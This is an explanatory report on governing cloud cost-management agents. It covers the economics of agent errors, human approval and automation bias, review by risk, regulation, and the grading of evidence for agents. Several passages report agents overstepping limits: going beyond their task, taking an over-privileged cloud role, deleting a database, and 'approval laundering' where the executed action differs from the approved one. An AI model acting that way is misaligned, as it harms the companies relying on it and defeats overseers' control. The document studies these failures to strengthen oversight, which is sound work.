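A company can work out whether an agent is worth using if it can estimate what a bad change costs. Suppose an agent makes 500 changes, each of which saves $480 a year, except that 2% of them are bad. Those ten changes save nothing, and each causes a loss. These figures are invented, but the method works with any others.

| Loss per bad change | Saved by 490 good changes | Lost through 10 bad ones | Net result | Break-even error rate |
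|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $235,200 | $20,000 | +$215,200 | 19.4% |
| $60,000 | $235,200 | $600,000 | −$364,800 | 0.79%, or 1 in 126 |

The agent is equally accurate in both rows, but a $2,000 loss might come from an undersized server that an engineer restores within the hour, and a $60,000 loss from a deleted disk whose contents the company has to reconstruct.

Let s be the saving from a good change, L the loss from a bad one, and p the share of changes that are bad. The agent breaks even when (1 − p) × s = p × L, or p = s / (s + L). If s is $480 and L is $60,000, the company loses money when more than one change in 126 is bad.

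Mistakes vary in size, so L should be the average loss, and a few expensive mistakes can account for most of it. If nine of the ten bad changes cost $2,000 each and one costs $60,000, that one change in 500 causes more than three-quarters of the damage. The average loss is then $7,800, and the break-even rate falls from 19.4% to 5.8%.

The result also depends on how long the savings last, because the loss from a mistake happens only once. If each saving lasts three years, the 500 changes save a net $105,600 even at $60,000 per mistake. That optimistically assumes the company keeps the same servers for that long.

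A company with a 2% error rate can break even by cutting that rate to 0.79%, or by using backups or delayed deletion to bring the average loss below $23,520. Reducing the loss is often easier to arrange and check, since an engineer can test a backup in an afternoon, while establishing a low error rate takes many trials. Published error rates are of limited use here. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* reports 7.1% "agent-induced errors" for DualLane, an operations agent with over a year in production, but an agent's error doesn't always lead to a harmful change.

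### When one assumption is behind every change

The calculation so far assumes that mistakes are independent, which makes more than 20 bad changes out of 500 very unlikely. But an agent often applies the same reasoning to every server. Suppose all 500 changes assume that the last 14 days of usage include the peak, and there is a 2% chance that this is false for all 500 at once.

The average result is the same as before, a gain of $215,200 or a loss of $364,800, but the possible outcomes are much further apart. In 98% of cases, the company saves $240,000. In the other 2%, every server is too small at the end of the month, and the company loses $1 million at $2,000 per server or $30 million at $60,000 per server.

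A *canary* limits the loss by applying a change to a small part of the system first. If the agent shrinks ten servers and waits until the month-end accounts have run before shrinking the rest, a false assumption costs $20,000 or $600,000, in each case one-fiftieth of the full loss.

A one-month canary forgoes a month's savings of $40 on each of the other 490 servers, so it costs $19,600 if the assumption was right. If each bad change costs $2,000, the canary prevents a loss of $980,000 in 2% of cases, which is also worth $19,600 on average. It then roughly pays for itself, and the company mainly gains protection from the worst case. If each bad change costs $60,000, the canary turns an average loss of $364,800 into an average gain of about $204,000.

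These results depend on the canary revealing the problem. A one-week trial that ends on the 20th misses the month-end peak, and a canary of ten web servers won't expose a fault that affects only databases. Canaries are also poor at finding scattered mistakes. If each change independently has a 2% chance of being bad, a ten-server canary will show no problem about 82% of the time. Since an agent can work through 500 servers in minutes, the software that carries out its changes has to enforce the wait between the canary and the remaining servers.

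For permanent deletions, even ten bad changes may be too many. The company can make the action reversible by having the agent disconnect a disk, keep it for a full accounting cycle and delete it only if nobody has needed it. The company pays the disk's usual monthly charge while it waits. Commitments can't be made reversible this way, but a company can buy them in monthly portions and stop buying when usage falls below the forecast. Until then, it pays on-demand prices for usage the commitments don't yet cover.

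## Human oversight: who approves a change and who answers for it

Some of an agent's changes, such as deleting a disk or buying a three-year commitment, are hard or impossible to undo, so companies often have a person approve them first. How much harm this prevents depends on what that person knows and does before approving.

### What makes an approval effective

An approval is *effective* if the reviewer has the evidence to judge the change, the time to examine it, the competence to understand it and the power to refuse it. If an agent proposes halving the size of the web shop's database server, the reviewer has to see the server's memory use and Friday evening's load, not only the monthly saving. She may need half an hour to check these. She has to know what happens when a database runs short of memory, and she must be able to refuse even if the company misses its savings target.

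A *confirmation click* can stop an accidental command and leaves a name in the log, but it doesn't show that the reviewer read anything.

*Review after the fact* means that someone checks a change after the agent has made it. It can reveal repeated mistakes, and it limits the harm if the team can still undo the change. Someone who checks purchases every Monday would catch a mistaken Savings Plan within AWS's seven-day return window, unless the month ended first. A weekly check would often come too late for a disk that the provider erases after 48 hours. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking only an agent's finished output doesn't reliably catch its errors, so people also need to supervise the work while it is going on.

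Some products let a reviewer do more than approve or reject a change. Amazon's Bedrock Agents has two kinds of human check, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). With "user confirmation", a person accepts or rejects the proposed action. With "return of control", the person can also edit it, for example by changing the number of processors from four to six. Editing helps when the reviewer already knows the right value.

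### "A person approves each change, so it is safe"

This argument depends on five premises:

1. The reviewer can see what the change will do.
2. The reviewer examines it.
3. The reviewer can tell a bad change from a good one.
4. The reviewer refuses the bad ones.
5. The system does exactly what the reviewer approved.

If each of the first four held for 90% of bad changes, independently of the others, approval would stop only about 66% of bad changes (0.9^4). The evidence suggests that some of the four hold much less often.

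The first premise fails when a prompt shows a command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt gave the user too little information to decide. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the script run whatever code it contains.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside even a clear description of it. For example, a reviewer who reads "Resize server 14 from eight processors to four" can't tell from the request whether the agent shrank server 13 last week and server 14 now takes its overflow.

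The fifth premise can fail too. The same paper cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the user approved. A delay can have a similar effect without any deception. If an engineer approves a resize on Tuesday morning and the software carries it out on Friday evening, the conditions she checked may have changed. An approval should therefore cover one exact change and expire after a set time.

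The largest test of the second premise comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. This rate alone is weak evidence, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of an agent's requests if 98% were harmless. So Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

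Testers refused about 17% of these dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains much of the decline, but it doesn't explain why testers approved about five in six at the start. They worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so an engineer in charge of a live service might well do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace most of these prompts with an automated check.

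The fourth premise is doubtful because people approve actions that go beyond an agent's task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for one day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who decided on every action individually approved 40% of the overreaching actions and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

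Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. Of the 34 participants in this group, 30 allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven allowed a public post that the user was travelling. Without the airport call, the share of unrequested actions they allowed falls to 32%. Accepting a helpful extra in one's own inbox harms nobody, but at a company, the person who approves it may not have the authority to do so, for example if an agent that was asked to list idle disks also offers to delete them.

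Pressure at work can also lead reviewers to approve changes they are formally free to refuse, for instance when a release is waiting. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than growing trust in the agent.

### Automation bias in expert reviewers

Someone who reads a proposal carefully can still misjudge it because a machine made it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that this bias persists with new AI tools, although its strength varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

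Medicine provides some of the clearest experiments because researchers can compare experts' answers with a known diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

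| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with correct suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The order of the suggestions also resembles that of a cost agent's recommendations, the first of which may be easy and correct.

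Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The group given only correct advice chose the right main diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group given deliberately wrong advice in three of the six cases.

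This gap mixes two effects, because the first group also benefited from good advice, and it averages over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had correct advice, the gap on the other three would be about twice as large, or 29 percentage points.

Other results are less worrying. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimate before seeing the AI's. They dropped a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In another 29, the AI led them to correct a mistake. The 560 include cases in which the AI was right, so the 7% isn't the share of bad advice that they accepted. Making their own estimate first may have helped, because it gave them something to compare the advice with.

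Results also depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine had recruited online workers who had no stake in the task. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks from their own jobs. An SRE who reviews a change to her own service is closer to those experts than to Anthropic's testers. But the radiologists in the mammography experiment were also experts, so expertise alone does not prevent automation bias.

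Two studies of AI agents are closer to IT work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants readily noticed when the agent's code visibly failed, but they often missed defects in code that passed the available checks, and they remained confident. Many ran general checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and some misread evidence of it.

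Better displays may not be enough to make human review of agents more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People who read a log of the agent's steps missed small errors with a large impact. A new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

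For cost changes, it is sensible for the engineer to write down the smallest server she would accept before she sees the agent's proposal. She should then run a check that would fail if the proposal were wrong. For example, replaying Friday evening's traffic on a server of the proposed size could show that it is too small, whereas a dashboard showing no problems on a Tuesday is only a general check. Nobody seems to have tested these precautions on cost recommendations.

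### How often people let agents act without asking

Many users avoid approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. By the summer, a quarter of all interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command.

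Of the 290 reports of file damage, 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval, typically because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

Anthropic interprets its own data more favourably. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so they may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening. The company concludes that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. That is plausible for an agent that spends an hour rewriting a program, but it would not have helped PocketOS, whose founder says its database disappeared within nine seconds.

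Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic estimates that they make up 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API, although Claude itself classified the actions. At that rate, about four in every 500 actions would be irreversible, and a company could review those four carefully. About half of this traffic comes from software engineering, so an agent that manages disks and commitments may well take a higher share of irreversible actions.

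Outside coding tools, people still seem to supervise agents closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. These figures don't measure how many errors people catch.

### What it costs to review everything

Reviewing every cost change an agent proposes can be worthwhile if each change saves enough, despite the common objection that an agent saves no work if someone has to check everything it does. In the earlier example, 500 resizes each save $480 a year, or about $240,000 in total. If a proper review takes half an hour of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, reviewing them all would cost $25,000 and occupy one engineer for six weeks. If the agent instead proposed deleting 500 unused disks that cost $2 a month each, the same reviews would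 cost more than twice the annual saving.

Reviewing every change may also not be enough to make the changes worthwhile. In the earlier example, 2% of the 500 changes are bad and each bad one costs $60,000. If reviewers catch half of the ten bad changes, the company avoids a loss of $300,000 but still ends up $89,800 worse off, including the cost of the reviews. Reviewers would have to catch 65% of the bad changes for the company to break even. Yan's participants blocked about 60% of unrequested actions when they decided on each one, and Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Neither figure comes from engineers reviewing server changes, but a company that relies on a rate above 65% should have its own evidence for it.

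More reviews can even make each one worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who catches every dangerous action among the first C requests. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points per request, down to a minimum of 20%. If ℓ is the number of requests so far, the chance is:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore catches half of the dangerous actions around the 50th request and a fifth from the 65th onwards. Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents. 57% of the dangerous actions got through when software sent all 125 to this reviewer, and 42% got through when it sent only the riskiest 64%.

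As Turan stresses, the result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it doesn't show how real people behave. The modelled reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers, even overnight. Two-thirds of the actions were also dangerous, which no company would tolerate in a working agent. The model gives good reason to expect a limit on how much review is useful, but the 64% figure applies only to this example.

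In one group of Yan's experiment, a language model screened the actions first and asked the participant about only ten of the 18, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved 46% of those seven, slightly more than the 40% in the group that saw every action. Reducing the number of prompts didn't make these people more careful, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

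### Review by risk

Under *review by risk*, a company's reviewers focus on the changes that could do the most harm. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, Microsoft argued for this in a response to a US government consultation, saying that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

A rough rule can show which changes these are. Let p be the chance that a change is bad, q the chance that the reviewer catches it if it is, L the loss it would cause and c the cost of the review. The review pays for itself if p × q × L is greater than c. With p at 2%, q at 50% and c at $50:

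- For an undersized server that would cost $2,000, a review is worth $20, so it isn't worth doing.
- For a deleted disk that would cost $60,000, a review is worth $600, or 12 times what it costs.

The rule does not account for good changes that the reviewer wrongly refuses. It also treats changes as independent, so when many small changes depend on the same assumption, the company should add up their possible losses.

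Any such scheme needs someone to rate the risk, and raters disagree. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles. As a pragmatic reviewer it rated 87 of them safe, and as a cautious one only 45. Real engineers may agree more or less than this, but a company can't assume that "high risk" means the same thing to everyone. It is easier to apply fixed criteria, such as whether the change affects production, whether anyone can undo it and how much money it commits. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in the prompt whether an action is recoverable.

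Automated checks can take over some routine decisions. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment. Requiring a tester's approval as well would have raised that to 89.6%, a gain of less than one percentage point, because testers refused only six of the commands the check missed. The company also describes a case from its own offices that could easily arise in cost work. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account, but the check stopped it.

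These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and they don't include how often the check blocked harmless commands in the experiment. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant prompts don't lead to safe behaviour, but notes that the check still misses 11% of dangerous commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

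People may also review plans better than single steps. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. They probably reject many plans because they want the work done differently, not because the plan is dangerous, but the rejections show that they read the plans. A cost agent's plan could state the assumption behind all 500 resizes, that the last 14 days include the peak. An engineer who closes the accounts every month would spot the error at once, whereas 500 separate requests would each look reasonable.

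The amount of review can also depend on the agent's record. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) adapts the error budget, which is the amount of failure an SRE team decides in advance to accept over a period. It proposes that the agent's freedom grow or shrink with the remaining budget. For example, a company might accept two harmful resizes per quarter and require approval for every further change after the second. This works only if someone notices the harmful changes, and it is unsuitable for mistakes so expensive that the company can't accept even one.

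Average accuracy is a poor guide to how much review an agent will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, probably because the system that needed less review was better at identifying its doubtful cases.

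### Who should approve the changes IBM's agent proposes

IBM's FinOps agent sorts its recommendations by who should handle them. In the plan that Vo and colleagues published, it files an audit record for changes that the FinOps team can make alone and assigns the rest to the SRE team.

An audit record at best allows review after a change is made, and the plan doesn't name anyone who has to read it. Assigning a ticket to the SRE team could lead to an effective approval. The agent decides which of the two happens, so if it wrongly considers a database server unimportant, it also bypasses the person who would have noticed the mistake. It would be safer to send every change to the SRE team by default and have ordinary software allow exceptions only for items on a fixed list, such as test servers.

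The evidence on the ticket also depends on which product made the recommendation. In the published data model, an action from Turbonomic has fields for risk, severity and how critical the system is to the business. A rightsizing recommendation from Apptio has only the resource, its current use, the suggested size and the estimated saving. A ticket built from Apptio's data alone would give the finance team most of the information it wants but leave out what an SRE needs to approve the change.

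The FinOps and SRE teams have different interests. If the agent shrinks a production server, the FinOps team can report a saving of $1,680 a year, but the SRE team has to repair the server if it fails on Friday evening. A FinOps manager who approves such changes alone is therefore risking someone else's service. If the decision is left to an SRE, she has little reason to accept any risk, because her team gains nothing from the saving.

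The person who answers for the service should have the power to refuse a change, because she knows the load and has to deal with a failure. But she should have to state what would go wrong in terms others can check, such as "memory use reaches 100 GB at month-end". Otherwise she could keep every oversized server indefinitely. If the two teams still disagree, a manager responsible for both the cost and the sales of the checkout page should decide. Charging the server's cost to the team that runs it would also help, since that team would then benefit from the saving as well as deal with any outage.

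For the web shop, the approvals might look like this:

| Proposed change | Who approves it | What that person needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off test servers at night | Their owner, once, as a standing rule | Which servers the rule covers and who uses them at night |
| Shrinking a production server | The SRE responsible for the service | Load and memory use over a full accounting cycle, and how to restore the old size |
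| Deleting a disk | The owner of the data | When a program last read it, and the result of a backup test |
| Buying a commitment | The budget holder, after the SRE team confirms the expected usage | The total cost over the term, pending resizes and the return deadline |

Standing rules such as the first one work only if they allow or forbid an action outright, without leaving it for later approval. A third group in Yan's experiment wrote its own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved most of what the assistant asked for. They let through 60% of the unrequested actions, the worst result of the three groups, yet felt no less in control than the others. The web shop's rule should therefore allow the agent to shut down listed servers and forbid it to shut down any others.

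### The crawl, walk, run model

The FinOps Foundation has long described progress in cost management in three stages, crawl, walk and run. Under its *FinOps Maturity Model*, organisations start small and expand a practice when its business value justifies the effort. At the FinOps X conference in June 2026, Ishita Vyas, who leads the Foundation's community in the Asia-Pacific region, presented a version for agents. Nhem describes this version as a way to think about how teams move from automated alerts to agentic cost management.

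A collection of prompts from the FinOps Foundation applies the stages to AI in more detail, though Vyas's version may differ:

| Stage | Suggested use of AI | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Explaining costs and answering questions | They use the answers |
| Walk | Analysis and recommendations | They validate the results |
| Run | Possibly workflows in which agents act | They stay involved in any action with financial consequences |

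IBM's prototype would belong to the walk stage by this scheme, as would AWS's FinOps Agent.

The condition for the run stage covers nearly everything a cost agent does, because even switching off a test server at night has financial consequences. If the Foundation means that a person must approve each action, teams at the most advanced stage would need the most approvals. The condition is more workable if a person may also approve a narrow rule in advance. The stages also describe an organisation's maturity, but the harm depends on the change, so an experienced team can still lose a database and a beginner can safely let an agent switch off a test server.

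There is little public evidence of what practitioners think of the model. In its agenda, *Day 2 Keynotes*, the FinOps Foundation promised "an honest read" on which stage most teams are in, but Nhem's summary of the session doesn't include the answer. The summary covers talks by practitioners from Pinterest and MetLife on other subjects and attributes no opinion of the model to them. Morley's interviews are a better guide. He found reluctance to let agents change production without approval, which would put most organisations at the walk stage.

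### Which rules bind a cost agent

Most of the binding rules apply to the company, whatever tool it uses. They differ in which companies they cover and which of an agent's actions they affect.

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of listed companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting every year. These controls should give reasonable assurance that the company spends money only as its management has authorised. If an agent buys a $490,560 commitment without a valid approval, the purchase could therefore reveal a weakness in a listed company's controls. A single resize ticket is unlikely to matter for this assessment because the sums are small.

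A common control is *separation of duties*, which means that no one person can request, approve and record the same transaction. Agents can undermine it without anyone noticing. If IBM's agent worked through the FinOps manager's account and she approved its tickets, the log would show her approving her own requests. If one agent proposed purchases and another approved them, but both used the same model, the second might repeat the first's mistake even though they had separate accounts.

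Financial firms in the European Union have stricter duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. They must record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their IT systems under documented procedures. At a bank, these rules apply whether a cost agent or an engineer resizes a server. The bank remains responsible for compliance even if an outside provider supplies the agent. DORA doesn't apply to the web shop unless it also runs a regulated business such as a payment service.

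An ordinary cost agent will probably not count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The Act's high-risk uses include AI systems that serve as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. According to the Act's introductory text, such components protect the infrastructure itself or people's health and safety, and one example is fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. An agent that recommends smaller servers for a shop has no such function. If a data centre operator let an agent control its fire protection, that agent could count as high-risk.

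Telukunta and colleagues state that Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, would be enforceable for high-risk systems from August 2026, but that date has also changed. A law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported that month. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical digital infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

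Even companies that Article 14 doesn't bind can use it as a description of effective approval. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Guidance on agents from governments and standards bodies is mostly voluntary. Telukunta and colleagues mention an initiative led by the US standards agency NIST. One of the main difficulties it lists is that people cannot practically oversee agents in real time unaided. They also mention NIST's framework for managing AI risk and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. None of these binds the web shop by itself, but a customer or insurer can make a standard binding by writing it into a contract. Rules and dates change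 quickly, so a company should check the current text before relying on any of them.

### Who bears the loss

When an agent makes an expensive mistake, the loss normally falls first on the company using the agent. Cloud contracts usually make customers responsible for what happens in their accounts and cap what the provider has to pay. Terms vary, and large customers may negotiate better ones. Before it lets an agent act, a company should find out whether its contracts treat the agent's actions as its own, whether the cap covers lost sales, and whether its insurance covers them.

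Responsibility for a mistaken commitment is fairly clear. AWS's conditions for returning a Savings Plan concern the date, the price and the number of earlier returns, so a customer cannot return one after the deadline on the grounds that an agent bought it by mistake. Responsibility for an outage is less clear because the agent, the permissions and the provider's interface may all contribute, as in the PocketOS and Cost Explorer incidents. A record of what the agent proposed, what the reviewer saw and what the system then did would help settle disputes over who is responsible.

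A named person in the company should answer for each type of change, since an agent can't lose a budget or a job. That person should also set the conditions of the review. If a manager gives an engineer 200 tickets a day, she has about two minutes for each. If she then approves one that brings down the database, her name is on the ticket, but the manager decided how little time she had to review it.

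## Assurance: the evidence needed before an agent acts on a real budget

A manager who answers for an agent's changes needs a good reason to let the agent make them. *Assurance* sets out that reason in three parts: a claim about what the agent can safely do, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two.

Suppose the web shop claims that its cost agent disrupts someone's work in fewer than one in 20 resizes of test servers. Its evidence might be 59 resizes in a row without a disruption. The shop also needs an argument for why these 59 are a good guide to the next thousand, for example that they cover every kind of test server on the agent's list and nobody has changed the model since. Vo and colleagues gave no such argument when they counted valid tickets and claimed parity with a FinOps practitioner.

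Testing usually produces evidence before the agent gets access, while monitoring produces it afterwards and can reveal that a claim is no longer true. In certification, an outside body confirms that a product or an organisation meets a written standard. A certificate is evidence only for what the standard covers, so a certificate for how a vendor manages AI risks doesn't show that the vendor's agent will allow for Friday evening's load.

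### Five grades of evidence

Zhao and colleagues grade the evidence for each system in their survey by the most demanding evaluation behind it.

| Grade | Evaluation | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | None, only a design or proposal | The design is feasible | Whether it works |
| E1 | A benchmark, including faults that researchers inject | How accurate the system is compared with others | How it handles faults that arise by themselves |
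| E2 | A replay of past incidents from production | How accurate it is on a realistic mix of cases | How it would do without hindsight |
| E3 | A user study, shadow mode or a deployment | That people use it | Whether results improve |
| E4 | A controlled comparison in production that measures recovery and harm | Whether results improve | Whether they would improve elsewhere |

A grade applies only to the component evaluated. If a company has run a data collector for years, but the language model that interprets the data has been tested only on old incidents, the evidence for the model's diagnoses is still E2.

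The grade also describes the experiment rather than its result, so a controlled comparison in production would count as E4 even if it showed that an agent had made the service worse.

### From old data to live servers

The same survey arranges the settings for an evaluation as a ladder, in which each rung adds realism and risk. For a rightsizing agent, the rungs might look like this:

| Rung | What the agent works on | What success shows | What it can't show |
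|---|---|---|---|
| Static data | Usage records with known answers | It picks the right size from the data it receives | Whether it would look for the right data itself |
| Replay | Last year's bills and telemetry, one month at a time | Its sizes fit the load that followed | How the service would have run on them |
| Sandbox | A copy of the shop with artificial traffic | It can carry out a resize and undo it | How it copes with real customers |
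| Shadow mode | Live data, with its proposals recorded but not carried out | Its advice holds up on current data | What its changes would do |
| Canary | A few live servers | The effect on cost and service there | Rare failures, and other kinds of server |

Zhao and colleagues add that nobody should make a claim beyond the highest rung on which they evaluated the system. A month of good advice in shadow mode doesn't support the claim that an agent can safely carry out that advice.

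Live trials don't make replay and sandbox tests unnecessary. A replay can include twelve month-ends, while a one-month canary includes only one. A sandbox allows tests that would be reckless on a live system, such as cutting the connection halfway through a resize.

Shadow mode is better at proving an agent wrong than at proving it right. Suppose the agent proposes replacing an eight-processor server with a four-processor one that has less memory. If the program needs six processors on Friday, the proposal was wrong. If it never needs more than three, the proposal may still be wrong, because nobody has seen how the program behaves with less memory or how long it takes to restart.

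### Why evidence thins as authority rises

A company can measure how often an agent gives wrong advice by comparing its answers with an expert's, but it can measure how often an agent harms a live service only by letting it act on one. Zhao and colleagues say this is why evidence gets weaker as authority increases, since an experiment with real actions exposes production to the error it is supposed to measure. Twelve of the 22 language-model systems they audited have E3 evidence, but most of it concerns advice or investigation. Of the two systems with write access, one is supported by a small user study and the other by benchmark results.

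*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a wider review that includes computer networks, found the same gap. The evidence was comparatively strong for agents that read data and diagnose faults, and much less complete for agents that change configurations or run without supervision. Two of the studies it cites let agents carry out changes, one through 150 Linux administration tasks in a sandbox and the other through repair scripts for faults in small services. Bilal and colleagues conclude that neither study supports broad autonomy in production.

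The more damage an action can do, the rarer mistakes have to be, and it takes more trials to show that they are that rare.

*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, is the most detailed account from a company. It describes how Google gives agents more authority in steps. An agent first proposes repairs that an engineer must approve. It may act alone only in specific, well-defined situations, and only after a sustained and statistically significant success rate on incidents for which engineers have verified the correct repair. Google's AI Operator currently needs approval for critical operations but repairs minor incidents by itself. If the software that carries out its repairs detects an unusual risk, it sends the request to an engineer instead. Engineers can also pause all agents at once.

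Google's published results follow the usual pattern of strong evidence for AI advice but not for repairs AI makes alone. In a randomised comparison, on-call engineers who saw an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause of an incident contained it in 10% less time. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but they give no success or error rate for the repairs it makes alone.

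### Narya, a controlled test in production

The only E4 evidence in the survey by Zhao and colleagues concerns Narya, which Microsoft put into service on Azure in June 2019. Azure's physical computers, called hosts, run the virtual machines that customers rent as servers. When a host fails, every virtual machine on it goes down. Levy, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions*, describe how Narya tries to act before that happens:

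1. Monitoring software collects signals from each host, such as disk errors and driver timeouts.
2. A set of 51 expert rules and a machine-learning model predict which hosts are about to fail. The model looks seven days ahead.
3. Narya chooses from a short list of plans. One plan keeps new virtual machines off the host, moves the running ones elsewhere and sends the host for repair. Another does nothing.
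4. It makes this choice partly at random, counts the interruptions that follow and moves towards the plan that causes the fewest.

The random choice makes the hosts under each plan comparable, so a difference in interruptions is probably due to the plan. Across nine experiments, there were 26% fewer interruptions with Narya than with Microsoft's previous fixed plan. For March 2020, the estimated reduction is 26.2%, and always choosing the best plan would have achieved 35.4%. These percentages cover only the Azure interruptions caused by the hardware problems that Narya targets.

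Narya achieved this even though about one in five of the hosts it flagged was a false alarm and it caught only about half of the relevant failures. A company that looked only at prediction accuracy might have rejected it. False alarms did little damage because the plans were mild and tightly limited. For instance, Narya caps how many hosts in a cluster one rule can take out of use at once.

The experiments also showed that the engineers' expectations could be wrong. After a few good offline tests, the team expected a quick restart that preserves customers' virtual machines to help with a certain disk error. In production, the restart failed on all 51 hosts that tried it because they did not pass the preliminary checks. Another plan for the same error did help, but that experiment ran from July to December 2019. Half of the experiments that reached a result took a month or longer.

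A firmware update in mid-2020 distorted even this careful measurement. It made one rule flag many more hosts, including healthy ones. The old plan would have handled these false alarms badly, so Narya's advantage over it looked much larger. Levy and colleagues recognized that Microsoft would probably have repaired the old plan in the meantime, so they published a corrected, lower figure. A company can overstate a cost agent's savings in the same way if it compares the agent with a wasteful practice it would have ended anyway.

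Narya predicts with rules, decision trees and a neural network. Unlike a language-model agent, it can't invent a new action or follow an instruction in a ticket. Its results show that software can safely act alone if the list of actions is short and someone measures the outcome, but not that a language model would do as well. Narya handles hundreds to thousands of requests a day, which gives Microsoft far more trials than most companies could collect. In 2024 it became part of a larger system that, according to Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, reduced reboots by more than 36%.

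### A worked case: write access for a rightsizing agent

The web shop has 60 test servers and 140 production servers. Its agent recommends server sizes, and an engineer makes the changes. The shop is now considering giving the agent write access, first to the test servers and later to 40 production servers that the agent has recommended shrinking. The figures in this case are invented.

| | Test servers | Production servers |
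|---|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1 resize in 20 disrupts someone's work | Fewer than 1 resize in 126 makes the shop miss its targets for speed or availability |
| Scope | 60 listed servers, on weekdays | 40 listed web servers, no databases, never on a Friday |
| Evidence before access | Sandbox tests and 59 supervised resizes | Replay of a full year, two months of shadow mode, then a canary |
| Error budget | 3 disruptions a quarter | 1 harmful resize |
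| Rollback | Old size back within 15 minutes | Old size back within 15 minutes, under Friday's load |

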